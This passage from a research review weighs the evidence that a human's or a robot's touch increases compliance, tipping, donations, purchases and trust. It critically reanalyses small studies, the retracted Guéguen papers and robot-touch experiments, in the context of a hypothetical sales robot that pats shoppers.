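A large shop trial that found no extra purchases after a robot's pat would satisfy people who think the pat is too weak to matter, but critics who object to feigned care would still object to the attempt. If the trial found that pats increased sales, the argument that they are too weak to matter would fail. People who regard touch as ordinary conduct could keep their view, but they would have to show that customers can recognise the influence and refuse it.

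## Does a human touch make people comply, tip and trust?

A brief touch from another person probably makes people slightly more likely to agree to a small request. Psychologists have reported this since the 1970s, in phone booths, restaurants, streets and shops. But most of the experiments were small, and the person who touched people usually knew which result the researchers hoped for. A journal has also retracted two papers on touch by Nicolas Guéguen, who wrote much of the later research. The evidence on tips is fairly consistent, the evidence on purchases is older and sparser, and there is almost no evidence that touch makes people trust someone.

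### Coins, tips and questionnaires

In 1976 Fisher, Rytting and Heslin had a library clerk briefly touch some people's hands as they returned a book. *A situational touch* (Camps and colleagues, 2012) reports that women felt better and rated the clerk more favourably after the touch. The clerk did not ask for anything, so the experiment did not measure compliance, which Kleinke tested a year later. Banissy recounts in Behavioral Scientist that people who found a coin in a phone booth were more likely to give it back if the previous caller touched them, though they were giving up only a coin that was not theirs.

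The Midas touch effect takes its name from an experiment on tips. Crusco and Wetzel (1984), in *The Midas Touch*, had waitresses briefly touch some customers on the hand or shoulder while returning their change. Customers tipped an average of 12.2% of the bill without a touch, 14.4% after a touch on the shoulder and 16.7% after a touch on the hand. The difference between hand and shoulder could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that touching the hand works better. The touch did not change how customers rated the waitress, the atmosphere or the meal.

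Banissy estimates that a server with ten $50 tables a night, five nights a week, could earn close to $6,000 more a year by touching customers. That estimate uses the figure for touching the hand. Averaging the two kinds of touch gives about $4,400. Both estimates assume that regular customers keep responding to touch as strongly as they did the first time.

*Failure of Tactile Contact to Increase Request Compliance* (Guéguen, Afifi and colleagues, 2011) lists reports of higher tips from several other teams between 1986 and 2003, and experiments by Luangrath and colleagues in 2020 had similar results. Tips are therefore the best-supported part of the Midas touch effect. But a diner tips after the meal, as a gift to the person who touched them, while someone choosing between two pans is judging a product and has not yet spent anything.

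In one of the larger experiments on compliance, *Increasing compliance with a request* (Vaidis and Halimi-Falkowicz, 2008), a woman working for the experimenters asked 180 men and 180 women to fill in a short or a long questionnaire. She touched each person once, twice or not at all. More people agreed after one touch than after none, and more still after two. Without a touch, people were less willing to take the long questionnaire than the short one, but touch increased agreement to both. Touch worked better on men than on women. A woman made every request, so the experiment did not test whether a man's touch would have the same effect.

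### Touch and sales

Jacob Hornik of Tel Aviv University ran the best-known experiments in shops. In one, someone handed shoppers a catalogue as they entered a large bookshop and lightly touched some of them on the upper arm. The shoppers who were touched stayed almost 63% longer than the others, spent nearly 23% more and rated the shop more favourably. The touch came before they shopped and without a request to buy anything, so any effect had to last while they walked around the shop.

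A gain of 23% is suspiciously large for a second's contact. If it were reliable, one might expect bookshops to have staff routinely touch customers on the arm. Perhaps staff find this too awkward, as Luangrath and colleagues' work suggests, but it is at least as likely that the 23% figure is an overestimate.

Another of Hornik's experiments is closer to the pan-shop case, because a seller touched customers while recommending a product and the researchers recorded whether they bought it. According to Camps and colleagues, supermarket shoppers were more likely to taste and to buy a product if the demonstrator touched them. Smith, Gier and Willis reported a similar result in 1982. Both experiments are more than thirty years old, and trying a supermarket sample is a much smaller decision than spending an extra 200 yuan on a pan.

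The other studies of purchases cited in Guéguen and colleagues' 2011 paper are Guéguen's own. In one of them, restaurant servers touched customers while suggesting a dish. So the evidence that a human touch leads people to buy things comes mainly from three research groups, and the work of one is now in doubt.

### The average effect

In 1993 the communication researcher Chris Segrin pooled 49 studies of non-verbal influence, with 9,977 participants in all. Thirteen of the studies tested touch, and their average correlation with compliance was r = .21. This number runs from 0, if touch makes no difference, to 1, if everyone agrees after a touch and nobody agrees without one. When the touch group and the control group are the same size,

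r = (share agreeing with touch − share agreeing without) ÷ (2 × √(p × (1 − p)))

where p is the share of all participants who agree. If half of them agree, the divisor is exactly 1 and r is simply the gap between the groups. An r of .21 then means that 60.5% agree with a touch and 39.5% without.

The same r means a smaller gap when few people agree to a request. If 11% agree overall, r = .21 corresponds to 17.6% agreeing with a touch and 4.4% without. In the earlier illustration, a pat raised sales of an extra from 10% to 12%, which is an r of only about .03. A touch could therefore have a much weaker effect in shops than in Segrin's studies and still earn a large company money.

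Segrin's average may well be too high. According to Guéguen and colleagues, the successful experiments typically had about 30 to 40 people in each group. If the true effect were as large as Segrin's average, a gap between 39.5% and 60.5%, an experiment with 35 people per group would have only about a 42% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 88 per group. More than half of such small experiments should therefore have failed to find the effect, yet in 2012 Camps and colleagues described the results as consistently positive and named a single exception. The most likely explanation is that some researchers found no effect and did not publish, which would inflate the published average.

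Guéguen and colleagues did publish a study in which touch had no detectable effect. Six graduate students approached 281 students outside a campus building, touched about half of them on the forearm for a second and asked them all to give blood that day. With a touch, 64 of 141 agreed (45.4%), and without one, 67 of 140 (47.9%). Only 16 of those who agreed after a touch turned up, and 15 of those who agreed without one. The margin of error on the difference in agreement runs from about 14 points in favour of no touch to 9 points in favour of touch. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of 21 points, though a gain of five is still possible. The paper also gives the number of students as 281 in one place and 291 in another, a small error that matters more given the problems in Guéguen's other work.

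The team's explanation is that touch works for easy requests and fails for demanding ones, such as those involving a needle. The experiment with the long questionnaire counts somewhat against this, because touch helped there too. *Tactile Contact as a Marketing Tool*, a study of a health education programme for crack cocaine users, also counts somewhat against it. The study found a statistically significant link between touch and returning for a second visit, but the researchers concede that it had little statistical power and wide margins of error. Paying 200 yuan more for a pan is harder than filling in a form and easier than giving blood, and nobody has shown where in that range touch stops working.

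Later meta-analyses are also positive. *Contact tactile et acceptation d'une requête* (Guéguen and Robert-Vincent Joule, 2008) concludes that the effect is real but seems to depend on what the researchers measure. *Customer responses to service providers' touch* (Saleh, Zmich and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of service staff. An earlier manuscript by Zmich, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of consumers' behavioral responses to interpersonal touch*, describes a medium-sized effect on behaviour that was stronger among Europeans. Pooling studies cannot correct the weaknesses they share, and the most important of these concerns the person who does the touching.

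### The toucher knows

Unlike a doctor in a double-blind drug trial, a waitress in a touch experiment knows who gets the treatment. If she also expects a touch to bring a bigger tip, she may smile longer, speak more warmly or stand closer to the customers she touches, and the researchers will attribute the effects of that behavior to the touch. Psychologists call this confederate bias. It can also affect who gets touched. A confederate who departs from a random list, even occasionally, will probably touch people who look approachable, and they are more likely to agree anyway.

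This bias could explain most of the findings so far, including the advantage of two touches over one, because a confederate who expects two touches to work better may ask more confidently after the second. It is a less obvious explanation for the bookshop result, because the person at the door had no part in what customers bought later, though a warmer greeting might have put them in a better mood.

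In *The virtual midas touch* (2009), Antal Haans and Wijnand IJsselsteijn of Eindhoven University of Technology tested whether people become more helpful after a touch sent by someone elsewhere. Participants felt the touch through a strap on the upper arm containing small motors. More people helped after such a touch than without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Haans and IJsselsteijn argued that the effect was still about as large as in published studies of real touch. This is weak support, because the results of a small experiment are compatible with a wide range of effects, including none, and the published studies may overstate the effect of real touch.

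Five years later, Haans and colleagues tested the bias more directly in *A virtual Midas touch?* (2014). In one experiment the confederate knew whether the participant had received a touch through the device, while in the other the confederate did not know and so could not treat the two groups differently. From both experiments and a meta-analysis, they concluded that touch through a device can increase helping about as much as ordinary touch.

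If that is right, a warmer manner cannot be the whole explanation for the Midas touch effect. But this conclusion relies on all the results together, so it is less convincing than one from a single large blind experiment would be. The participants also helped someone rather than bought anything. Nobody seems to have repeated the restaurant or supermarket experiments with staff who did not know which customers had been touched, which would be almost impossible when a person does the touching.

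### The Guéguen papers

Guéguen is a professor of marketing at the Université de Bretagne-Sud in France. He and his co-authors have published experiments on touch involving surveys, spare change, tips, restaurant orders, medication and dating. The 2011 paper on blood donation cites eight of his earlier works on touch. Nick Brown and James Heathers have questioned his research for years because many of the results looked impossible.

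In February 2025 the journal *Perceptual and Motor Skills* retracted five of his papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Five studies from "Bust Size and Hitchhiking" author retracted*. Two of them, from 2002 and 2007, examined whether touch affects people differently when they notice it. For the later one, *Touch, compliance, and awareness of tactile contact* (2007), a woman reportedly asked 368 female smokers for a cigarette and touched some of them on the forearm. The paper reported that touch made the smokers more likely to agree, and that those who noticed the touch responded differently from those who did not. Camps and colleagues cite the 2002 paper for the opposite finding, that noticing made no difference, but neither result can be used now that both papers have been retracted.

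The editors' reasons for the five retractions included implausible methods, missing ethics approval and consent, and data that were implausible or wrongly analysed. They also objected to outdated reference lists, which Brown considered a poor reason to retract a paper. Brown told Retraction Watch that the studies could not have been carried out as described and that the problem affects dozens of Guéguen's papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more". Guéguen did not respond to the site's request for comment.

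Simple arithmetic can expose some of these problems. If 25 children each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their answers add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. An average of 5.13 is therefore impossible. A related check tests whether any set of answers could produce both the reported average and the reported spread. In a paper on women wearing red, which another journal retracted in 2022, four of the eight reported combinations failed such a check. Brown (2024), in *A blast from the past*, found two more apparent failures in a new paper by Guéguen and three co-authors about children's food preferences. Neither paper was about touch, but both bear on how far one can trust his other work.

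Guéguen's university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, but that did not mean his data were reliable. The university also asked a journal to retract his paper on high heels after an investigation found "serious methodological weaknesses and statistical errors", according to the journal's *Retraction Note*.

A third touch paper carries an expression of concern, a journal's warning that it has doubts about an article. In *Courtship compliance* (2007), Guéguen reported that young women were more likely to agree to a young man's request, such as for a phone number, if he touched their forearm. The journal *Social Influence* decided on the warning in 2024, citing concerns about the data's reliability, ethical consent and whether the findings could be replicated. According to the notice, whose text Retraction Watch published, the investigation remained open because Guéguen had not responded.

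Much of the case for the Midas touch effect does not depend on Guéguen's work. Other researchers ran the library, phone-booth, restaurant and bookshop experiments and compared one touch with two. Segrin's average dates from 1993, eight years before the earliest touch paper that Guéguen cites as his own. But most of the French evidence becomes doubtful, including the claims that touch raises tips in France, where the bill already includes service, and that a doctor's touch makes patients take their tablets. The stronger effect among Europeans in Zmich's manuscript is also doubtful if many of the European studies were Guéguen's.

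Doubtful findings still circulate. Banissy's book, published two years before the retraction, includes the cigarette experiment. *Touch as emotion regulation*, a review from January 2026, repeats Guéguen's finding that students volunteer more often for a class exercise after a teacher touches their forearm. Guéguen's paper on this was not among the five retracted in 2025, but a careful reader would want someone else to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

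The older studies need repeating too. No one appears to have published a large replication of the restaurant, supermarket or bookshop experiments that was preregistered, meaning that researchers committed to a method and analysis before collecting data. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large project that covered fields from economics to education. A success rate of about half is weak evidence about any single experiment, but there is no obvious reason to expect small studies from the 1970s and 1980s to do better than average.

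### When touch backfires

Touch can also have the opposite effect, depending on who touches and in what situation. Martin (2012) found that shoppers judged products more harshly and left sooner after a stranger brushed against them. This fits the later experiments in which accidental contact made shoppers tense, and Zmich's manuscript also describes negative responses to touch from other customers. Unlike a stranger in the aisle, a salesperson has a recognisable reason to approach.

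Dolinski (2010) found that Polish men helped and complied less after another man touched them, which he linked to homophobic attitudes. The waitresses in the tipping experiment and the confederate with the questionnaires were women. An average from experiments like these could hide bad responses in some pairs of people, and a shop that told all its staff to touch all its customers would get those responses too.

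Camps and colleagues tested whether rivalry makes touch unwelcome. They had 74 students race to finish a maze next to a confederate, who then patted some of them three times on the shoulder and wished them luck. Each student then divided 11 credits between themselves and the confederate, with each credit giving a chance to win a cinema ticket. Students who had been patted gave away 3.70 credits on average, while the others gave away 4.70. The patted students did not find the confederate any more unpleasant than the others did.

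A second experiment, with 54 students and 20 credits, compared rivals with partners. The pats reduced the average gift among rivals from 9.14 credits to 6.14. Gifts among partners rose slightly, from 9.50 to 10.00, just short of statistical significance. Only 21 students were in the competitive condition, and the confederates knew whom they had patted, so the exact figures deserve little weight. *Touch by an untrustworthy agent in a negotiation setting reduces compliance* describes a similar reversal with a computer character in virtual reality.

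These results matter for selling because a customer can see a salesperson as a helper or an opponent. A customer who has asked for advice about pans may welcome a pat on the arm, but one who suspects the shop is pushing the expensive pan may take the same pat as a tactic and buy the cheaper one, or nothing.

### Trust

People can comply without trusting anyone, as when they hand back a coin. Trusting someone means accepting a risk that depends on that person behaving well. Researchers have tested trust far less often than compliance. Many of the results cited in discussions of trust are about liking, but a customer can like a salesman and still check the price elsewhere. In *Friendly touch increases gratitude by inducing communal feelings*, for example, people who received a friendly touch from a confederate liked that person more and felt closer to them, with an average closeness rating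 of 4.33 against 3.81.

Economists measure trust with a two-player game in which an investor decides how much money, if any, to hand to a trustee. The trustee receives more than the investor sent and decides how much to return. The amount sent indicates trust, and the amount returned indicates whether that trust was deserved. Morhenn and colleagues had people play after a 15-minute massage or a 15-minute rest. After a massage, trustees returned more to the investors who had trusted them, but investors did not hand over more, so the massage made people more generous but not more trusting.

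Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The (Null) Effect of Affective Touch on Betrayal Aversion*, looked at the risk itself. Their 120 participants could take a safe 50 Swedish kronor or rely on a stranger. If the stranger played fair, both received 75 kronor, but if not, the participant got 40 and the stranger 110. Participants stated how likely fair play had to be before they would take the risk. They then did the same for a lottery with identical payments. Most people who demand better odds from the stranger than from the lottery are guarding against betrayal, so

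betrayal aversion = lowest acceptable chance with a stranger − lowest acceptable chance in the lottery

If touch makes people more trusting, it should shrink this difference. Each participant played once while an experimenter behind a curtain stroked their forearm with a soft brush, and once without the stroking. Participants found the brush pleasant, but it had no significant effect on betrayal aversion, donations to UNICEF or risk-taking in a separate game. Brushing from behind a curtain is very different from a friendly pat, and the experiment may have removed the social message that makes touch persuasive. It also made the results less likely to reflect a confederate's charm.

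Koppel and colleagues mention one contrary result. Levav and Argo found that physical contact made people take more financial risks, especially when a woman tapped them on the shoulder. But people may have taken those risks because they felt more secure in general, rather than because they trusted the person who tapped them.

In *Effects of mediated social touch on affective experiences and trust*, 37 people watched a funny film while signalling their amusement to someone they believed was in the next room. About half felt that person's replies as squeezes from a device in their hand, and the rest saw a square change colour. Each then received 20 euros and could send any part of it to the other person, who would get double that amount and might return some. Those who felt the squeezes sent 6.21 euros on average, and the others sent 6.83. With so few participants, the margin of error is about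 four euros, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

A customer who relies on a seller's advice about pans takes the same kind of risk as the investor, because bad advice costs the customer money and may earn the seller more. Neither the massage, the brush nor the device made people measurably more willing to take that risk.

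## Does a robot's touch do the same?

In laboratories, a robot's touch has sometimes had the effect psychologists report for human touch, mainly when the robot made a small request. In one experiment, students were more willing to follow a robot's suggestion when it patted them, and in another, they worked longer at a dull task after a robot stroked their hand. Results are mixed when people have to give money away, and touch has not reliably made people trust a robot. None of the experiments described here recorded whether anyone bought anything.

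Researchers can program a robot to use the same words, voice and gestures whether or not it touches someone, whereas a waitress may be friendlier to the customers she touches, which could distort the result. But the robot experiments are no larger than those on human touch. Most had 10 to 35 people in each group, and most used toy-like robots about half a metre tall, less than half the height of a Pepper.

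### Three pats and a language course

*The persuasive power of robot touch* describes the experiment most like the pan-shop case, a counselling session run by Hoffmann and Krämer. A robot touched a person without being asked while it recommended something, and the researchers noted the person's answer.

Each of the 48 students sat facing a Nao and talked with it about their studies. A hidden operator in another room triggered the robot's scripted lines and gestures, a setup known as Wizard of Oz. The researchers told each student to keep a hand on a box in front of the robot, supposedly so that they could measure skin conductance. They did not measure it, and the box was a shoebox full of books that kept the student's left hand within the robot's reach. With half of the students, the robot leaned forward four times during the conversation and patted the back of that hand, three pats each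 time. With the other half, it made the same movement slightly higher and touched nothing.

During one set of pats, the robot mentioned a course in Business English, said it was popular and would look good on a CV, and asked whether the student was interested. Among students who gave a clear answer, 17 of 21 (81%) said yes with the pats, compared with 10 of 21 (48%) without them.

The paper reports that of the 27 students who said yes, 63% (17) had felt the pats and 37% (10) had not. These percentages are easy to mistake for the rates of agreement in each group. Quoting them as "63% agreed after a touch" understates agreement in both groups and the gap between them.

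The paper gives p = .02 for this difference, based on a chi-squared test, which is an approximation that becomes less accurate in small samples. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It gives the chance that 27 yes answers would split at least this unevenly if someone dealt them out at random between two groups of 21. The chance that exactly k of them land in the touch group is

P(k) = C(27, k) × C(15, 21 − k) ÷ C(42, 21)

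where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the chances for 17 or more gives 2.6%. An equally lopsided split in the other direction, with 10 or fewer, has the same chance, so the total is 5.2%, or p = .052. That is just over the usual limit of .05.

This recalculation does not refute Hoffmann and Krämer, because Fisher's test is cautious with small samples and they had predicted that touch would increase agreement. But it shows that their result depends on a few answers. The researchers excluded six students, three in each group, who gave ambiguous answers such as "maybe". Counting them as refusals lowers the rates to 71% and 42% and raises p to .08. The researchers also excluded a woman from the touch group because she strongly disliked touch and had rated the robot badly. If she had stayed in and turned the course down, p in the main comparison would be .06.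 Her exclusion matters for commercial use because some customers also dislike touch.

The gap of 33 percentage points also has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 56 points. It corresponds to a correlation of .35, well above Segrin's average of .21 for human touch, and it would be surprising if a robot's three-fingered plastic hand persuaded people better than a human one. The experiment's small size is a simpler explanation. With 21 people in each group, a gap must reach about 30 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would be large even if the true effect were smaller. If the true effect were as big as Segrin's average, the experiment would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

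Most of the other results were null. After the conversation the experimenter dropped a pile of papers, and 13 of 23 students in the touch group helped to pick them up, compared with 9 of 23 in the other group, a difference chance could easily produce. But the experimenter had not touched anyone, so this tested whether a robot's pat makes people more helpful in general, an effect a shop would not need. The pats also didn't improve opinions of the robot. Students rated it 2.90 with the pats and 2.94 without, on a scale from 1 to 5 for qualities such as warmth.

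Students in the touch group did report feeling better during the conversation (4.08 against 3.67) and less negative afterwards, but these were 2 of 13 questionnaire measures. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Neither result would be significant with ordinary two-sided tests.

Amusement might explain both the agreement and the better mood. Students smiled or laughed 55 of the 96 times the robot patted them, and 26 of the 96 times its hand passed over theirs. In interviews, some described the pat as calming or encouraging, and others thought it merely emphasised what the robot was saying. One woman at first thought the robot had broken. Nobody pulled their hand away, but the researchers had told everyone to keep it on the box, whereas a shopper can step back.

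The request was also easy to agree to, because the students only had to say they were interested in the course, not sign up or pay. Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that later experiments ask people to register. Some students who say yes to a friendly robot would presumably not do so, just as some shoppers who say they like a pan don't buy it.

### Dull work and risky games

*Does a Robot's Touch Encourage Human Effort?* (Shiomi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by a Japanese team that measured effort rather than just verbal agreement. A 42 cm robot with soft sponge hands asked 33 students to repeatedly drag circles across a screen into a square. The students could stop whenever they liked, but did not know that the task would end after ten minutes.

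The robot made its request to 11 of the students without touch. It had another 11 hold its hand while it asked. The remaining 11 also held its hand, and the robot stroked theirs with its other hand. The students it stroked dragged more circles and worked longer than either of the other groups. Holding the robot's hand without the stroking made no detectable difference. Accuracy was between 90% and 92% in all three groups, so the extra work was not careless.

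This is some of the best evidence that being touched by a robot can have an effect that touching the robot does not. But with 11 students in each group, one or two unusually patient people could change the averages, and Shiomi and colleagues note that the statistical power was low. The stroking robot also moved more than the robot whose hand the students held, so its movement may have held their attention. Hoffmann and Krämer avoided that problem by having their robot make the same gesture without contact. Shiomi and colleagues' paper extends an earlier report of the same work by Nakagawa and colleagues, so the two are not independent confirmations.

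In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, Ren and Belpaeme (2024) tested whether touch makes people follow bad advice. Thirty-eight people played a computer game in which each click inflates a balloon and adds one cent to the player's winnings. The player can bank the money at any point but loses it if the balloon bursts, which happens after an unpredictable number of clicks. Each person played once alone and three times with a Nao robot that urged them to keep clicking. In one of the rounds with the robot, they touched it briefly when it invited them to, for example with a handshake or a high five. In another they held it on their lap, and in the third they did not touch it.

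The usual measure of risk-taking is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. It was 62 with brief touches, 61 with the robot on the player's lap, 56 when the robot only talked, and 55 when people played alone. Talking and touching together made people take more risks, but talking alone made almost no difference. Average winnings in the three rounds with the robot were between €9.31 and €9.53, with no significant differences. Touch moved people towards what the robot recommended without leaving them better off, which critics fear will also happen in shops.

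The comparison with the pan shop is limited because the players touched the robot at its invitation and the game offered no real money. The researchers also attribute the effect to the robot's social character, because 36 other people who tapped a plastic box during the game did not take significantly greater risks. That is plausible, but people may have become slightly bolder with the box too, since the box groups averaged 59 and 60 pumps, against 57 without touch. Finding a significant rise with the robot but not with the box does not show that the robot had a larger effect. Testing that would require comparing the two directly, ideally using a box that talked.

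### Requests for money

Asking people for money is closer to selling than asking whether they would like a language course. In *Social Touch in Human–Robot Interaction*, Willemse and van Erp (2018) put people on a couch beside a Nao and showed them two frightening films. The 67 participants were aged 18 to 78, a much wider range than in the student experiments. At eight moments the robot spoke soothing words and, in the touch group, laid its hand on the person's shoulder for 10 to 40 seconds. With the others, it moved its arm and head without touching them. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot by moving the limbs of a second Nao in another room.

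Afterwards the participants could donate part of their €30 fee to robot research. In the touch group 33% donated, compared with 37.5% of the others, and the average gift was €3.98 with touch and €4.62 without. Both groups offered to stay about 25 minutes longer to fill in more questionnaires. The margin of error on the difference in the share of donors runs from about 27 percentage points lower with touch to 19 points higher. An increase as large as the 33 points in the counselling experiment is hard to reconcile with that range, but an increase of 10 points is still possible.

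Willemse and van Erp suggest that people are less willing to part with their own money than to do an easy task. Timing may also matter, since they asked for a donation on a questionnaire after the film, while Hoffmann and Krämer's robot made its suggestion during the pats, as the robot in the pan shop does. *The persuasive power of robot touch* reports that an earlier experiment by Willemse, Toet and van Erp, in which a robot also touched people's shoulders during a frightening film, found no effect on donations either.

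A hug may do more. *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch* (Valori, Fan and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which a human-sized teddy-bear robot made people more generous by hugging them back. The robot asked 36 people in Japan to hug it, chatted with them for ten minutes and then asked for donations for earthquake victims. It hugged half of them back and patted them as they talked. Eleven of those 18 gave money, compared with 8 of the 18 it did not hug back, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average gift was significantly larger after a returned hug, though a few generous people can shift an average in groups this small. Everyone hugged the robot, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without any touch.

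The largest test took place outside a laboratory, at Boston's Museum of Science. In *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, 2009), staff gave each visitor five one-dollar notes for taking part. A robot about 1.2 metres tall, with an expressive face, explained how it worked, then asked the visitor to donate to research at the MIT Media Lab. With some visitors it first held out its hand and waited for them to shake it. Staff had told these visitors that it might, so they were expecting the contact and could decline it, unlike the customer in the pan shop.

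The handshake had opposite effects on people who came alone and people who had company.

| | Robot offered a handshake | No handshake |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor alone | 41.4% of 29 gave, average $1.69 | 72.9% of 59 gave, average $2.59 |
| Visitor with others | 97.0% of 33 gave, average about $4.30 | 72.9% of 74 gave, average $2.73 |

The contrast between the rows is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show in the totals. Across both rows, nearly the same share of visitors gave money after the robot offered its hand (44 of 62, or 71%) as without the offer (97 of 133, or 73%). Perhaps visitors with friends or family watching felt mean refusing the robot a dollar after shaking its hand, while people alone with a large machine found the outstretched hand uncomfortable.

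That explanation is speculative. Visitors chose whether to come alone, and those who did may differ from families in other ways that affect how they respond to a robot. Siegel also reports that the effect varied with the sex of the visitor and of the robot's recorded voice. Visitors gave more to a robot with a voice of the opposite sex when it did not offer its hand, and more to one with a voice of their own sex when it did. Siegel analyzed four factors, which produce 15 separate effects, across seven outcomes, making 105 tests. If nothing affected anyone, about five of them would still look significant. The contrast between lone and accompanied visitors is much stronger than significance requires, but the finer patterns need repeating before a shop or a regulator relies on them.

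When the couch and museum experiments are combined and weighted by size, the share of people who gave money is about 3 percentage points lower with touch, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. This estimate is rough because it mixes long touches on the shoulder with handshakes and hides the opposite effects in the museum. Still, it doesn't support the idea that touch reliably makes people more likely to give money.

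In a related bargaining experiment, Fukuda and colleagues had people consider unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or reject the split. As *The persuasive power of robot touch* summarises the result, a robot's touch on the arm weakened the brain's response to unfairness but did not change people's behaviour. If the same happened in a shop, a customer touched by a robot might resent a high price less without being any more likely to pay it.

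Bevan and Fraser found that people in different places cooperated more in a negotiation after shaking hands through a robot, which transmitted the handshake between them. People may well respond to such a handshake as a gesture from the human at the other end. The result is therefore more relevant to remote meetings than to a robot that pats a customer on its own.

### Trust

A customer who takes a robot's advice about pans has to trust both its knowledge and its intentions. Touch might affect those two kinds of trust differently. Ren and Belpaeme asked their players to rate the robot before meeting it and again after their first game with it. Among players who had touched it briefly, the average rating for benevolence rose from 3.0 to 4.8, while the ratings for reliability and competence fell. Shoppers who see a robot as kind but not very capable might enjoy its company without being convinced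 by its advice.

The falls may simply reflect the robot's poor advice, because it kept urging people to pump balloons that then burst. After the first game, trust did not differ significantly between players who had touched the robot briefly, held it on their laps or not touched it. Each group had only about a dozen players, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In Willemse and van Erp's study, participants whom the robot had touched scored higher on emotional trust (4.80 against 4.42) and on a more general measure of trust (4.26 against 4.11), but neither difference was statistically significant. Half of the participants had played games and chatted with the robot before the films, which made them like it more but did not strengthen the effect of touch. A short friendly chat may therefore not make a shop robot's pat more welcome, though months with a companion robot at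 home could be different.

In Siegel's museum study, trust followed much the same pattern as donations. Visitors tended to trust a robot more after it offered a handshake if its voice was of their own sex, and less if its voice was of the opposite sex, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. A shop could not rely on a handshake to make its robots seem trustworthy to every customer.

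Some research suggests that trust depends on how well the robot does its job. Valori and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot helped older adults with a task. The participants reported more trust if the robot touched them, but only when it made no mistakes. If the same holds for selling, a pat could make good advice more appealing but do little for bad advice. However, customers can seldom tell at once whether advice about a pan is good, and may discover a mistake only after weeks of cooking.

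Valori and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether people who already trust a robot are more willing to accept its touch. They showed 152 people four short comics in which one character touched a sad character to comfort them, and the sad character touched back. In two of the comics, one character was a robot, which either gave or received the comfort. The readers rated how trustworthy the characters were and how appropriate and pleasant the touch seemed.

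Readers trusted the robot less than the humans, especially when the robot was the sad one. The gap was widest for ability, or how capable the character seemed. Readers who generally trusted technology saw less difference between robot and human, and they also found the robot's touch more appropriate. This fits the idea that trust makes touch welcome, rather than that touch creates trust. But nobody in the experiment felt a touch, and people who tend to trust technology may also differ from others in other ways. The results suggest only that trusting customers might object less to a pat, not that it would work better on them.

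### Liking, mood and talking about oneself

A robot that people like might sell more even if its touch does not directly change their decisions. Here too, the results vary with what the researchers measured. Hoffmann and Krämer found no gain in liking. Students in Shiomi and colleagues' experiment rated the stroking robot as somewhat friendlier, but the difference was not quite significant. In Willemse and van Erp's couch experiment, people whom the robot touched felt more intimacy with it than the others did (4.47 against 3.84). Their heart rates also fell during the film, by less than one beat a minute on average, while the others' rose by about one. Yet they gave no more money, so liking and calm are poor substitutes for a record of what people do.

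People who watch a robot touch someone else may respond differently from people who are touched themselves. Cramer and colleagues, like Arnold and Scheutz, tested this with videos, but later papers give conflicting accounts of Cramer and colleagues' results. *The persuasive power of robot touch* reports that touch made the robot seem more reliable to viewers, while Shiomi and colleagues report that it seemed less dependable. It is therefore best to check the original papers before using those results.

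*Humanoid Robot Touch May Influence Mood and Emotional Expression* (Nandi, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment on mood in which 30 people in Japan spent 20 minutes telling a small humanoid robot about their personal worries. The robot stroked the hands of 16 of them with velvet at about six centimetres a second, a speed that suits the nerve fibres that respond to gentle stroking. It did not touch the other 14. The journal *Scientific Reports* had accepted the paper but not finished editing it.

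The people whom the robot stroked reported fewer negative moods after the conversation than before, and they used more emotional words. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in mood, distress, rapport with the robot or attitudes towards robots. Talking about one's worries for 20 minutes may improve anyone's mood, so the improvement in the stroked group may not have come from the stroking. With so few people, the researchers could also have missed a medium-sized effect.

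Touch may also get people to say more about themselves. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* describes a counselling experiment in which Pepper held people's hands while they talked about stress at work or in their studies. They became more attached to the robot, partly because it seemed more empathetic, and were more willing to confide in it if it had a human-like voice. What a customer confides could be more useful to a seller than the touch itself, because a companion robot that learns about its owner's worries while holding their hand could use them to sell something weeks later. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

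### The missing record of purchases

Shop trials of robots that did not touch anyone provide a baseline, though not a very encouraging one. The talking robot at the Japanese bedding shop made more people stop but did not visibly raise sales, and nobody can tell how much of the rise in ASD's takings its robots caused. A company that compared patted customers with ordinary shoppers might credit the pat with sales that came from the robot's novelty, advice or coupons. The right comparison is with customers who met the same robot and heard the same words but were not patted.

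Such a trial would be simple to design. Each time the robot recommended a pan, it would randomly either pat the customer or, as in Hoffmann and Krämer's experiment, make the same movement without contact. The till would record what the customer bought. Researchers would need to count returned goods and later visits, because a customer who gives in to a pat may regret the purchase or avoid the shop. They would also have to include customers who stepped away from the robot, since leaving them out would make the pat look more effective than it was.

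The main difficulty is finding enough customers, about 7,700 in the earlier example of a small rise in sales. Roughly 75 people a day stopped to look at the bedding shop's robot, assuming it was alone at the entrance for about four of the trial's 12 days. At that rate, one robot would need more than three months to reach that many. A company with a large fleet could finish much sooner, but it would have no obligation to publish the results.

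The laboratory results cannot show whether a robot's touch would persuade shoppers. Most of the robots had a hidden operator who triggered each gesture or guided the robot's arm, while a shop robot would have to detect without an operator when a customer is close enough and willing to stay. The participants had also agreed to meet a robot for research, and many received a fee or course credit. Shoppers who are carrying bags or looking after children may be less patient.

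| Outcome | Experiments | What happened with touch |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | *The persuasive power of robot touch*: 48 students, robot patted their hand | 81% agreed to a suggestion, against 48% without the pats, but the result is borderline |
| | Ren and Belpaeme: 38 people touched a robot that urged them to take risks | They took more risks and won no more money |
| Effort | Shiomi and colleagues: 33 students, robot stroked their hand | They worked longer at a dull task |
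| Money given | Willemse and van Erp: 67 people, robot touched their shoulder | No detectable difference |
| | Siegel: 195 museum visitors, robot offered some of them a handshake | Accompanied visitors gave more, lone visitors gave less |
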